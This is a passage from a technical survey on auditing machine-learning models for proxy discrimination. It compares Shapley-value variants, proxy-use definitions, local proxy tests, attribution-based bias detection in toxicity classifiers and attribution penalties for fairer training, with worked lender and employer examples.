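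Ceccon and colleagues therefore measure how strong the proxies are together. They train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and report its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the lender's data, the career break alone gives an AUC of 0.8.

A high AUC shows that a model could infer the attribute, but not that it does. It also matters whether inferring the attribute helps the model fit its training labels. Ceccon and colleagues introduced biases into the training data of seven datasets and found that proxies combined with skewed labels were far more harmful than having too few examples of a group. This is expected, because a network that isn't given sex as an input can reproduce labels skewed against women only if other features reveal sex.

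### Shapley values that keep the correlations

The Shapley values calculated so far, usually called interventional, ignore the links between features, whereas conditional (or "observational") ones respect them. For a set S of known features, the two versions start from different averages of the model f:

- interventional: the average of f when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from random applicants
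- conditional: the average of f over applicants whose features in S match this applicant's

For the lender, let f be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and include sex as a column that the model ignores.

| Applicant | Interventional: sex | Interventional: break | Conditional: sex | Conditional: break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no break | 0 | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Man, break | 0 | −0.50 | +0.15 | −0.65 |
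| Woman, no break | 0 | +0.50 | −0.15 | +0.65 |
| Woman, break | 0 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The lender approves half of all applicants but only 20% of women. If sex becomes known first, the expected output for a woman falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If her career history is already known, learning her sex doesn't change the expected output, because the history determines the decision. The average of these two changes, −0.3 and 0, is −0.15.

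Conditional values can thus give credit to an attribute that the model never uses, which interventional values can't do. The amount of credit is harder to interpret. The values for men and women differ by 0.30, half of the actual gap in approval rates. If the file contained an exact copy of the career-break column, sex would more often be added after a column that already holds the career-break information, and its value would shrink from 0.15 to 0.10 without any change in the decisions.

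In the employer's case, the correlations reduce the credit given to sex, which the model does use. For a woman with a test result of 55, sex contributes +5 to the score in the interventional version and +2.5 in the conditional one. Both figures are nonzero even though men and women of equal ability fare equally.

### True to the model or true to the data

Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement about whether to use interventional or conditional values. Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost every purpose because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for managing financial risk. They object that calculating interventional values means running the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions when features are highly correlated. A compromise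 keeps the interventional calculation but uses only realistic combinations of features.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using health records for 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, whereas conditional values gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features. They suggest that conditional values could therefore expose a model's hidden dependence on a protected attribute that its developers left out.

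Their case for interventional values comes from a lending dataset. They ranked the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default, then set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. The math nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model the interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly how much the substitution changes the score. Still, the experiment illustrates that an applicant gains nothing from changing a feature the model doesn't use.

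For the opposite case they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, chose those genes from 1,000 in real cancer data, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to the correlated genes that the model had passed over. A scientist looking for genes cares about the biology and not about this particular model. (Training a different kind of model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, made the interventional values better at this too.)

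An auditor who wants to know what the lender's model computed therefore needs the interventional version. The conditional version helps to find dependence through proxies, but it requires the protected attribute to be on file, and an auditor who has the attribute can compare approval rates directly. Chen and colleagues concede that analysing correlations would also find substitutes for a missing attribute. Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues' method for linear models assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is false when sex is coded as zeros and ones.

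### Causal versions

Interventional Shapley values are computed by setting the model's inputs directly, without accounting for how one feature affects another in the world. Causal Shapley values include these effects by using a diagram of which features cause which. Setting a feature to a value then changes the features it causes but not the features that cause it.

Suppose the lender's female applicants take more career breaks because they do more of the childcare. Setting sex to "woman" then raises the share of applicants with breaks to 80%, and sex gets an attribution of −0.15 for women, as in the conditional version. Suppose instead that the association arose only because the lender advertised to men in one industry and to women in another. Setting sex would then not change applicants' careers, and its attribution would be zero. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so the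 attribution depends on a causal diagram that the data can't confirm.

Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If sex affects careers, it always comes first and gets −0.30 for women and +0.30 for men. The 0.60 difference is the whole gap in approval rates. For the employer, sex would get zero, because men and women have the same average score after the adjustment. These results match the group outcomes only because the value for sex has become the group's average output minus the overall average, which anyone could calculate by counting.

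### Proxies inside a model

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) introduces quantitative input influence, a family of measures of how strongly inputs affect a system's outputs. One of them is how often the decision changes when a feature takes a random person's value and all other features stay the same. In the lender's case, the career break has an influence of 0.5 and sex has none. This measure is a randomised version of the flip test and, like it, misses any effect that sex has through the career break.

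Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, apply the measure to steps inside a model. A model has "proxy use" of an attribute if some intermediate result is both strongly associated with the attribute and influential on the output. They measure the association between an intermediate result X and an attribute Z as

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. For sex and career breaks it is only about 0.16, although the lender's rule produces a gap of 60 points. An analyst who sets the threshold for "strong" at 0.2 would clear the lender.

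Both conditions are necessary. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that lends in one mostly white ZIP code and one mostly Black one. ZIP codes reveal race, but the bank's criterion does not, so this isn't proxy use. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Fairness in Deep Learning* that a network discriminates by race if surname and ZIP code contribute most to a loan decision. The bank example undermines this shortcut, because explanations of the bank's decisions would also put ZIP code at the top.

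Another hypothetical bank favours applicants from white areas and hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. For example, it might make offers to interested applicants from white areas and uninterested applicants from Black areas. If half of each group is interested, both groups get offers at a rate of 50%. Race is not an input and the offers satisfy demographic parity, but the bank still sorts people by race before reaching its decision. Only examining the intermediate steps reveals this.

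Looking inside has a price, however. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use can depend only on the function a model computes and also meet four reasonable conditions:

- a model uses the attribute if changing that input alone can change the output
- replacing the attribute with something that predicts it perfectly does not alter the verdict
- adding an input that the model ignores does not alter the verdict
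- a model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute does not use it

The conflict arises, for example, in a model whose score adds 0.3 if one column records a person as a woman and subtracts 0.3 if an exact copy of that column does. Changing either column alone changes the score, so the model uses sex. Replacing the first column with its copy should not change this conclusion, but it makes the score zero for everyone, and a model with a constant output uses no features.

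They solve this by defining proxy use in terms of the steps written in the program. Two programs that make identical decisions can then get different verdicts, much as relevance propagation gives different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Their software handles decision trees and linear models, among others. In a neural network, a neuron would be a natural intermediate step. However, the search can miss a proxy made up of many different steps that each have little influence, and hidden layers often spread information this way. The search also assumes that the model's owner is not trying to evade detection.

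### Removing an attribute without strengthening its proxies

When developers find that a model uses a protected attribute such as sex, they often delete that column and retrain the model. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) shows how this can move the influence to a related feature. In its example, past interest rates depended on salary and race. A linear model trained without race gives weight to ZIP code, which had no effect on the original rates, and the weight grows with the correlation between ZIP code and race.

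The same happens with the lender that scored applicants as 0.6 × income − 0.3 × woman, if 80% of women and 20% of men have taken a career break and income is unrelated to either. A linear model trained to predict those scores without using sex as a feature becomes 0.6 × income − 0.18 × break − 0.06. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend including sex in training and averaging it out afterwards. Their method, the marginal interventional mixture, runs the trained model with each value of the protected attribute and weights the results by how common each value is. The table shows the results of both approaches for applicants with an income of 0.8.

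| Model | Man, no break | Man, break | Woman, no break | Woman, break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sex | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sex deleted before training | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Sex averaged out after training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Deleting the column reduces the average gap between men and women from 0.30 to 0.11, but the model now penalises career breaks, which had no effect before. Averaging removes the gap, and career breaks still have no effect.

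Grabowicz and colleagues tested their method with logistic regressions on COMPAS, German Credit and the Adult census data. The method removed the influence of the protected attribute and kept the influence of the two features most correlated with it close to the original. Most competing methods achieved smaller group disparities, but they used the protected attribute, changed the influence of related features or lost accuracy. Before the COMPAS test, the researchers deleted 500 records of Black defendants who did not reoffend, to worsen the racial bias in the data.

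The method therefore controls influence, but it can create a disparity. Applied to the employer's model, it would add 5 points to everyone's test result, and the employer would then hire 75 men and 50 women. To address this, Grabowicz and colleagues propose correcting the unfairly influenced feature before correcting the decision. Here, the employer would first model the test result itself and average sex out of that model. This step needs independent evidence of ability, and they warn that skipping this step, by accident or on purpose, results in indirect discrimination.

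### Explanations that apply only to men

An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other features are. An algorithm finds one by starting with all of the person's features and removing each one it can without losing the guarantee. If every minimal explanation of a decision includes the person's sex, changing only the sex would change the decision, so checking for this is a form of flip test.

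Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, extend these explanations to proxies by adding background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. In their example from the German Credit data, the model rates an applicant called Yahya a good risk. The explanation consists of his age, savings, length of last credit, marital status (single) and purpose (buying a car). Sex is not among these features, but the data contain no single women who want a loan for a car, so the explanation fits only men. Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya owes his rating to proxy discrimination.

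The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an explanation that happens to fit only men does not show that the model would have treated a similar woman worse. It is also doubtful that the constraint holds for real people, since it comes from a sample of 1,000 loans whose original codes contain severe errors.

Sonna and Grastien's theorem about equivalent models is more useful. They prove that whenever the background knowledge permits a proxy, two models can make the same decision about every real applicant even though a flip test finds that only one of them depends on the protected attribute. Suppose one model approves car loans for single men, another approves them for all single people, and no single woman ever applies for one. The two models make the same decisions in practice, but a flip test finds that only the first depends on sex, because it also runs them on a single woman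 applying for a car loan. The test's result can therefore depend entirely on how a model treats applicants who don't exist.

### A test for local proxies

Overall measures of association can miss a value that reveals the protected attribute of a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such values. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

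The test divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region where members of the group are most common. It calls the feature a proxy if their share there is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the required strength of evidence, the factor by which the region must multiply the odds that a person belongs to the group. The formula prevents the test from being harder to fail for small groups. With a fixed threshold of 95%, a region would need to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

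| Group's share of the population | Threshold with B = 3 | Threshold with B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 37% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

Sharma simulated data in which a group had a 20% share overall but was overrepresented in a narrow range of one feature's values. At one of the stronger settings, the group's estimated share in that range was 86%, above the threshold for B = 19, while the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. The estimated share therefore detects this kind of proxy better than correlation does.

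But the result depends heavily on B, which Sharma leaves to the lender. In the first example, women are 80% of the people with career breaks, so a career break multiplies the odds that an applicant is a woman by 4. The test counts the career break as a proxy at B = 3 but not at B = 19, a value Sharma uses for illustration, even though the lender's rule rejects 80% of women because of their career breaks. The test also ignores whether a model uses the feature. It examines one feature at a time, so it would miss the combination of first name and country. Sharma acknowledges this and relies on comparisons of group outcomes to catch combined proxies.

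Instead of deleting a proxy, Sharma adjusts it with a correction learned from the other features. In census data from California, the lowest levels of education were a proxy for one racial category at B = 3. In three of the four settings tried, a neural network's corrections made education less revealing of race while keeping 51% to 89% of the accuracy it added to an income prediction.

### Why a ranking of correlated features is unstable

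An auditor may find that a model relies more on ZIP code, a proxy for race, than on income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method can guarantee such a ranking for correlated features in the way that many users expect. They consider three properties:

- faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce
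- complete: the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties

The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which the first feature has the higher attribution and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. ("Complete" here does not refer to attributions adding up to a difference in output.) A stable ranking keeps the same order for every model, so it is unfaithful to the model in which the lower-ranked feature has the higher attribution.

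If the data and the training procedure are symmetric with respect to two features, each ranks as more important in half of the trained models. Caraker and colleagues infer that when a proxy and a harmless feature are correlated and have similar true importance, chance decides which one an audit of a single model ranks higher. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Conditional Shapley values do not avoid the problem when the features have equal causal effects. The experiments leave unclear how different the effects must be for the ranking to become stable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the order reverses in 48% of comparisons in one set of results and never reverses in another.

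The coin flip describes what happens when someone retrains the model. It doesn't make an attribution wrong for the model that the auditor examined, and Caraker and colleagues state that SHAP computes correct Shapley values for each model. If a bank has deployed a model that relies on ZIP code, that model affects its applicants, and the bank can't defend it by pointing to another model it might have trained. But an audit of one model can't support a conclusion about the bank's training procedure or about next month's version.

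One proposed remedy is to average the sizes of the attributions over 25 or more separately trained models and to report ties. This suits questions about the training procedure, but it could hide a problem in the deployed model. Even if that model used only ZIP code, the reported result would be a tie between income and ZIP code. Comparing outcomes between groups is often more robust. When two features are nearly identical, models that divide the weight between them differently still give real applicants almost the same scores, so the gap between groups also stays almost the same.

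### Images

In images, the proxy may not be a feature anyone can name. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks can recover patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Du and colleagues give the similar example of a network that identifies patients' sex from photographs of the retina, where even eye specialists see no cue to sex. No single pixel in these images represents race or sex. If a heatmap of a diagnosis highlighted part of a lung, nobody could tell whether the network had found a sign of disease there, a sign of race, or both.

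Du and colleagues recommend looking for the attribute in the hidden layers instead. One method uses a concept activation vector. The analyst collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, records the activations that both sets produce in a hidden layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The analyst then measures how the network's output responds to a small step in that direction, or adds the vector to the activations of other images and records the change. In a network that recognised doctors, moving the activations towards "not a woman" strongly increased the network's confidence that a picture showed a doctor.

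The two stages correspond to the two conditions for proxy use, that the layer carries the attribute and that the attribute influences the output. Finding race in a hidden layer of a diagnostic network meets only the first condition, since the network may not use that information for the diagnosis. The second stage takes a small step, which measures only a slope, and it does so along a direction that represents whatever separates the two sets of images. If most of the X-rays of Black patients came from one hospital, the direction could partly represent that hospital's equipment.

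## Whether attributions reveal and reduce biased predictions

The lender and the employer are constructed examples in which attributions don't match group outcomes. In networks trained on real data, the two might still match often enough to be useful.

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) proposed treating demographic parity as satisfied when the Shapley values of the protected attribute are close to zero. They had no access to the COMPAS tool, so they trained a copy to reproduce its risk scores. The average absolute Shapley value of race was 0.05 in the copy, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled the race column. However, the copy had race as an input and could have used it as a proxy for information that only the original tool had. The proposed test would also pass a lender's model that refuses everyone with a career break if it has no input for sex.

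### A test on hate speech classifiers

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test of whether attributions help to find individual biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and train a fairer one. The classifiers it studies label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the mere mention of a group can affect their predictions.

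The comments came from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets and mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and prompted three newer ones, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

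For each comment x, they replaced the words that name a group with words for another group and recorded how the prediction changed:

individual unfairness of x = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|.

Here f is the probability of the label the model originally chose, and the average is over the versions x′ that mention the other groups. This is a flip test on text. The measure works as expected with two groups, but with three religions, opposite changes can cancel. If the label's probability is 50% for a comment about Christians, 60% for the Muslim version and 40% for the Jewish version, the comment's individual unfairness is zero.

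They then calculated attributions for the original comment in 16 ways, including gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, attention weights and occlusion (leave-one-out applied to words). Relevance propagation was not among them. A comment's score was the attribution of its group word, or the one largest in magnitude if it had several group words.

### Finding biased predictions

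A useful attribution score should be large where swapping the group changes the prediction a lot. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating the score with individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted label, then averaging the absolute values of the correlations. Scores unrelated to unfairness would therefore still get a small positive value.

Gradient-based methods gave very different results depending on whether the numbers for a word's embedding dimensions were averaged with their signs or combined using the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table shows the correlations for race on Civil Comments.

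| Method | BERT, L2 norm | BERT, signed average | Qwen3-4B, L2 norm | Qwen3-4B, signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Occlusion scored 0.62 with BERT and 0.27 with Qwen3-4B. Attention weights also scored 0.62 with BERT, but only 0.14 with Qwen3-4B. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, scored 0.21 with BERT and 0.02 with Qwen3-4B.

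In the earlier example of a woman's name with relevances of +1 and −1, the signed average is zero but the L2 norm is 1.41. Wang and colleagues say the problem is that signed averages depend on getting the direction of each word's effect right. Cancellation between dimensions is probably the larger problem, because dropping the sign from occlusion, which has no dimensions to combine, changed its correlations only to 0.66 and 0.26. However, the L2 norm is never negative, so it can't show whether naming a group made a comment look more toxic or less.

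Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and L2-based scores detect biased predictions effectively. That conclusion is reasonable for BERT, where the best correlation accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness, but the figure for Qwen3-4B is only about 10%. The results were similar on Jigsaw and on a small set of tweets labelled by sentiment.

Occlusion's success is also not very surprising, since deleting a group word resembles replacing it. Anyone who already has a list of group words can make the replacement directly, so attributions are more useful where a replacement is hard to write. For instance, a comment about banning the hijab has no obvious Christian version. Attributions also worked with an incomplete list, as detection was nearly as good when Wang and colleagues looked at only five pronouns instead of 222 words for each gender.

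### Language models as judges

Another way to look for bias is to ask a language model. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes had influenced each of 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. In a second version, they asked the judging model to list the five words that most influenced the prediction, and flagged the prediction if the list included a group word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 norm of the gradient.

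| Way of flagging predictions | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Highest gradient scores | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The predictions that Qwen3-4B labeled as biased were less sensitive to race than the rest. The gradient was far better at identifying biased predictions. The half of the predictions flagged using the gradient contained 98% of the total unfairness, so an auditor who checked only that half would have missed 2% of it.

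Stronger judges might do better, but the effect of a swap depends on how Qwen3-4B responds to the altered comment, and a judge reading only the comment would still have to guess this.

The gradient's correlation with individual unfairness, calculated as before, was only 0.19, which suggests that most flagged predictions barely changed and a few changed a great deal. Part of the gradient's success may come from the model's confidence. When a probability is close to 0% or 100%, small changes to the input hardly move it, and neither does a swap. The gradient could therefore be picking out uncertain predictions rather than ones that depend on race. Ranking the same predictions by how close their probability is to 50% would be a useful control.

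### Why faithfulness did not predict success

Wang and colleagues used two deletion measures to test whether the most faithful attributions are also the best at finding bias. One, comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the output after masking the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so higher is better. These are some of the results for BERT and race.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Correlation with unfairness |
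|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion, signed | 13.16 | 0.62 |
| Gradient times input, signed average | 7.44 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 4.89 | 0.49 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, sign dropped | 0.79 | 0.66 |

DecompX, which tracks each word's share of the activations through the layers, had the highest comprehensiveness but only a middling correlation. Occlusion, when its scores were taken as absolute values, had the best correlation but nearly the lowest comprehensiveness.

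Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, deletion measures depend on the ranking of every word in the comment, whereas detection depends only on the group words, so a method can rank "idiot" and "disgusting" correctly and still score "Muslim" wrongly. Second, deletion measures mask words, while the unfairness measure replaces them. A further reason is the sign of the attributions. If it is dropped, words that counted against the prediction also rank near the top, and masking them raises the output. This lowers comprehensiveness but does no harm when the aim is to find large effects in either direction.

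An auditor therefore can't choose a method from a published faithfulness ranking. It makes more sense to compare each candidate method's scores with the effects of actual swaps on a sample of the model's own predictions.

### Choosing the fairest model

Developers often have several versions of a model and want to deploy the least biased. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained classifier, six of them debiased, and four sets of instructions for each of the newer language models. They ranked the versions by the average size of the attributions to group words in 200 to 500 validation comments, then compared this ranking with each version's average individual unfairness on separate test comments.

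No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments. For the newer language models, that direct measurement put the four versions in the right order, with a rank correlation of 1. It was also better at picking out the fairest version, and it usually takes less computation. Wang and colleagues advise against choosing models by their attributions.

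The fairness measures also conflicted. Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training comments with the groups swapped, reduced BERT's average individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the gap between the races in false negatives (toxic comments labelled non-toxic) grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Neither attributions nor validation measurements predicted such group gaps on the test comments better than chance.

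Attributions can work within one model and fail between models because their scale differs from one model to another. The following figures are invented.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions to the group word in three comments | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Effect of swapping the group (points) | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average attribution | 2 | 20 |
| Average effect | 4 | 2 |

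The attributions rank the comments perfectly within each classifier, but comparing them between classifiers is misleading, because classifier A is twice as unfair despite having much lower attributions.

Such differences in scale can arise between models that behave identically. If a developer multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides the weights that read the embeddings by 10, the model gives the same output for every comment, but its gradients with respect to the embeddings are a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes the relation between attributions and behaviour less regularly than this uniform rescaling does.

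Results from Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, fit this suggestion. They trained models with and without a constraint on the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates. They compared how Shapley values ranked the features in each version. For neural networks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 on data about children's urinary tract infections, 0.67 on COMPAS and 0.91 on data about bleeding in heart patients. For logistic regression, it was 0.95 or 0.96 on all three.

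The lowest of these figures comes from a network that detected about 1% of the infections after debiasing, compared with 53% before, so it satisfied the constraint by almost never predicting an infection. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining a network can also reorder correlated features without any debiasing. A comparison with networks retrained without the constraint would separate the effect of debiasing from that of retraining.

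### Penalising attributions during training

A developer can also use attributions to change the model. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to minimise

L = L(task) + α × L(debias),

where the first term measures errors in labelling comments, and the second is the average size of the attributions to group words. A larger α puts more pressure on the model to ignore those words. They tried several values and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation comments.

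The penalty consistently reduced the gap in false negatives for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. Penalties on attention and on the L2 norm of gradient times input were the most reliable. The figures for integrated gradients, which cover only BERT and race, include some losses as well. The two penalties in the table use different norms to combine the dimensions of an embedding.

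| Measure (percentage points) | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rate | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |

The gap in false negatives fell by more than half, but the gaps in accuracy and false positives grew. Accuracy itself fell by about one point or less. Wang and colleagues chose α separately for each fairness measure, so a single model may not achieve the best figure on all of them.

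Combining the penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness further. For race, individual unfairness was 0.55 points with counterfactual data augmentation alone, 1.47 with an L1 penalty on gradient times input alone, and 0.001 with both. A model that gave every comment the same probability would have an individual unfairness of zero, so such a low value is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

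A model trained with an attribution penalty can still reproduce skewed labels through proxies such as topics, names or dialect, just as it can when the protected attribute's column is deleted. Developers who use such a penalty therefore also need to measure gaps between groups.

Other penalties use layer-wise methods. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses relevance heatmaps to train image classifiers to ignore backgrounds, not protected attributes. Grau and colleagues proposed penalising the composition values of protected features, but did not test this in their paper.

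### Contributions that cancel between groups

Medical images have no words or columns that identify a patient's group, so a penalty has to work on the features the network has learned. In *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) compare how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to the scores of different groups. The output is a weighted sum of these features, so among patients with the same true diagnosis, the gap between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps in each feature's average contribution.

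Positive and negative gaps can cancel in this sum. Suppose one feature adds 0.30 more to women's scores than to men's, and another adds 0.28 less. The scores differ by only 0.02, but the gaps in the contributions add up to 0.58 when their signs are ignored. Özbulak and colleagues define a cancellation ratio,

C = 1 − |gap in score| / Σ|gap in contribution|,

which is 0.97 here. They add a penalty on the gaps in the contributions to an existing penalty on the gap in the output, and test the combination with three versions of the output penalty.

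They trained 960 models to recognise either malignant skin lesions or glaucoma. The protected attribute was gender for skin lesions and race for glaucoma. The table gives the lowest equalized odds difference, in percentage points, that each approach reached while keeping roughly the same accuracy as ordinary training.

| Output penalty | Skin lesions: alone | Skin lesions: with attribution penalty | Glaucoma: alone | Glaucoma: with attribution penalty |
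|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | 8.30 | 6.09 |
| Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | 8.34 | 7.17 |
| DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | 7.20 | 6.55 |

These are reductions of 9% to 39%. The cancellation ratio also fell, from between 0.63 and 0.83 to between 0.29 and 0.46.

However, the comparison gives the combined penalties an advantage. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths of each output penalty alone, but 25 combinations of an output penalty with the attribution penalty, and chose the setting that was fairest on the test data. The best of 25 attempts tends to look better than the best of five even if the attribution penalty does nothing. The same imbalance affects their main result, a measure of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, which improved by 1.5% to 10.6%. Giving every approach the same number of attempts would show how much of the improvement is real.

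A lower cancellation ratio also does not always mean a fairer model. A network can lower the ratio by combining the two features before the last layer. The combined feature has a gap of 0.02 and the ratio falls to zero, but every patient's score stays the same. Cancellation may even make a decision fair. When the employer adds 10 points to women's test results, the ratio is 1, the highest possible, because the adjustment exactly offsets the test's error. A penalty on the gaps in the contributions would push the model to abandon this adjustment. Özbulak and colleagues treat the ratio as a diagnostic, not a criterion of fairness, but the penalty discourages these gaps whether or not they make decisions unfair.

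### Which scores stay informative after debiasing

A model can have low attributions to a protected attribute while its group disparities persist. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether they could still use attributions to find biased predictions in BERT after training it with their penalties against race bias.

Occlusion and most L2-based scores still worked. The L2 norms of the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT lost little of their correlation with individual unfairness, and sometimes gained. Attention scores lost a lot, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Integrated gradients became less informative after gradient-based penalties, even with the L2 norm. (The signed averages of the gradient and DeepLIFT also changed little, but they had almost no correlation to lose.)

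An auditor should therefore ask which attributions the developer penalised and use a different kind of score. Occlusion is a sensible choice because it runs the model on an altered comment, so its result must reflect the model's behaviour. These experiments tested models that researchers had trained to be fairer, so they do not establish that the same scores would work on a model whose developer wanted to hide its bias.

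### Neckties and smiles

Researchers can also use attributions to check debiasing methods that did not rely on them. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They chose the training photographs so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie, at strengths from 0 to 0.8, and tested the classifier on photographs without this correlation. Neckties are a strong proxy for being male in CelebA.

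They applied five debiasing methods from the software toolkit *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025). One method changes only the threshold for predicting a smile. SavaniAFT and ZhangAL train the network further towards a fairness goal. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC use a concept activation vector to find the direction in a hidden layer that represents neckties, and reduce that direction's influence.

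To measure the result, Sztukiewicz and colleagues drew a rectangle around the usual position of the necktie and compared heatmaps from before and after debiasing. They used four measures:

- the rectangle's share of the total relevance
- the average fall in relevance per pixel inside the rectangle
- the share of pixels in the rectangle whose relevance fell
- whether the fall was statistically significant across the photographs

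With relevance propagation, the original network's heatmaps showed considerable relevance around the necktie. Changing the threshold did not change the heatmaps, since it doesn't alter the network. SavaniAFT and ZhangAL modestly reduced this relevance in the averaged heatmaps, and ZhangAL achieved the lowest equalized odds difference. The two ClArC methods moved the most relevance away from the necktie, and RR-ClArC nearly eliminated it in most cases. Both also reduced the equalized odds difference, although neither is designed to improve fairness, and both lost some accuracy. Sztukiewicz and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used integrated gradients and when they studied hats instead of neckties.

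They infer that making a network fairer moves relevance away from the protected attribute, and that moving relevance away makes the network fairer. Their results support this as a tendency, but it does not always hold. Any improvement in fairness from a new threshold comes without a change in relevance, and the method with the fairest predictions did not move the most relevance.

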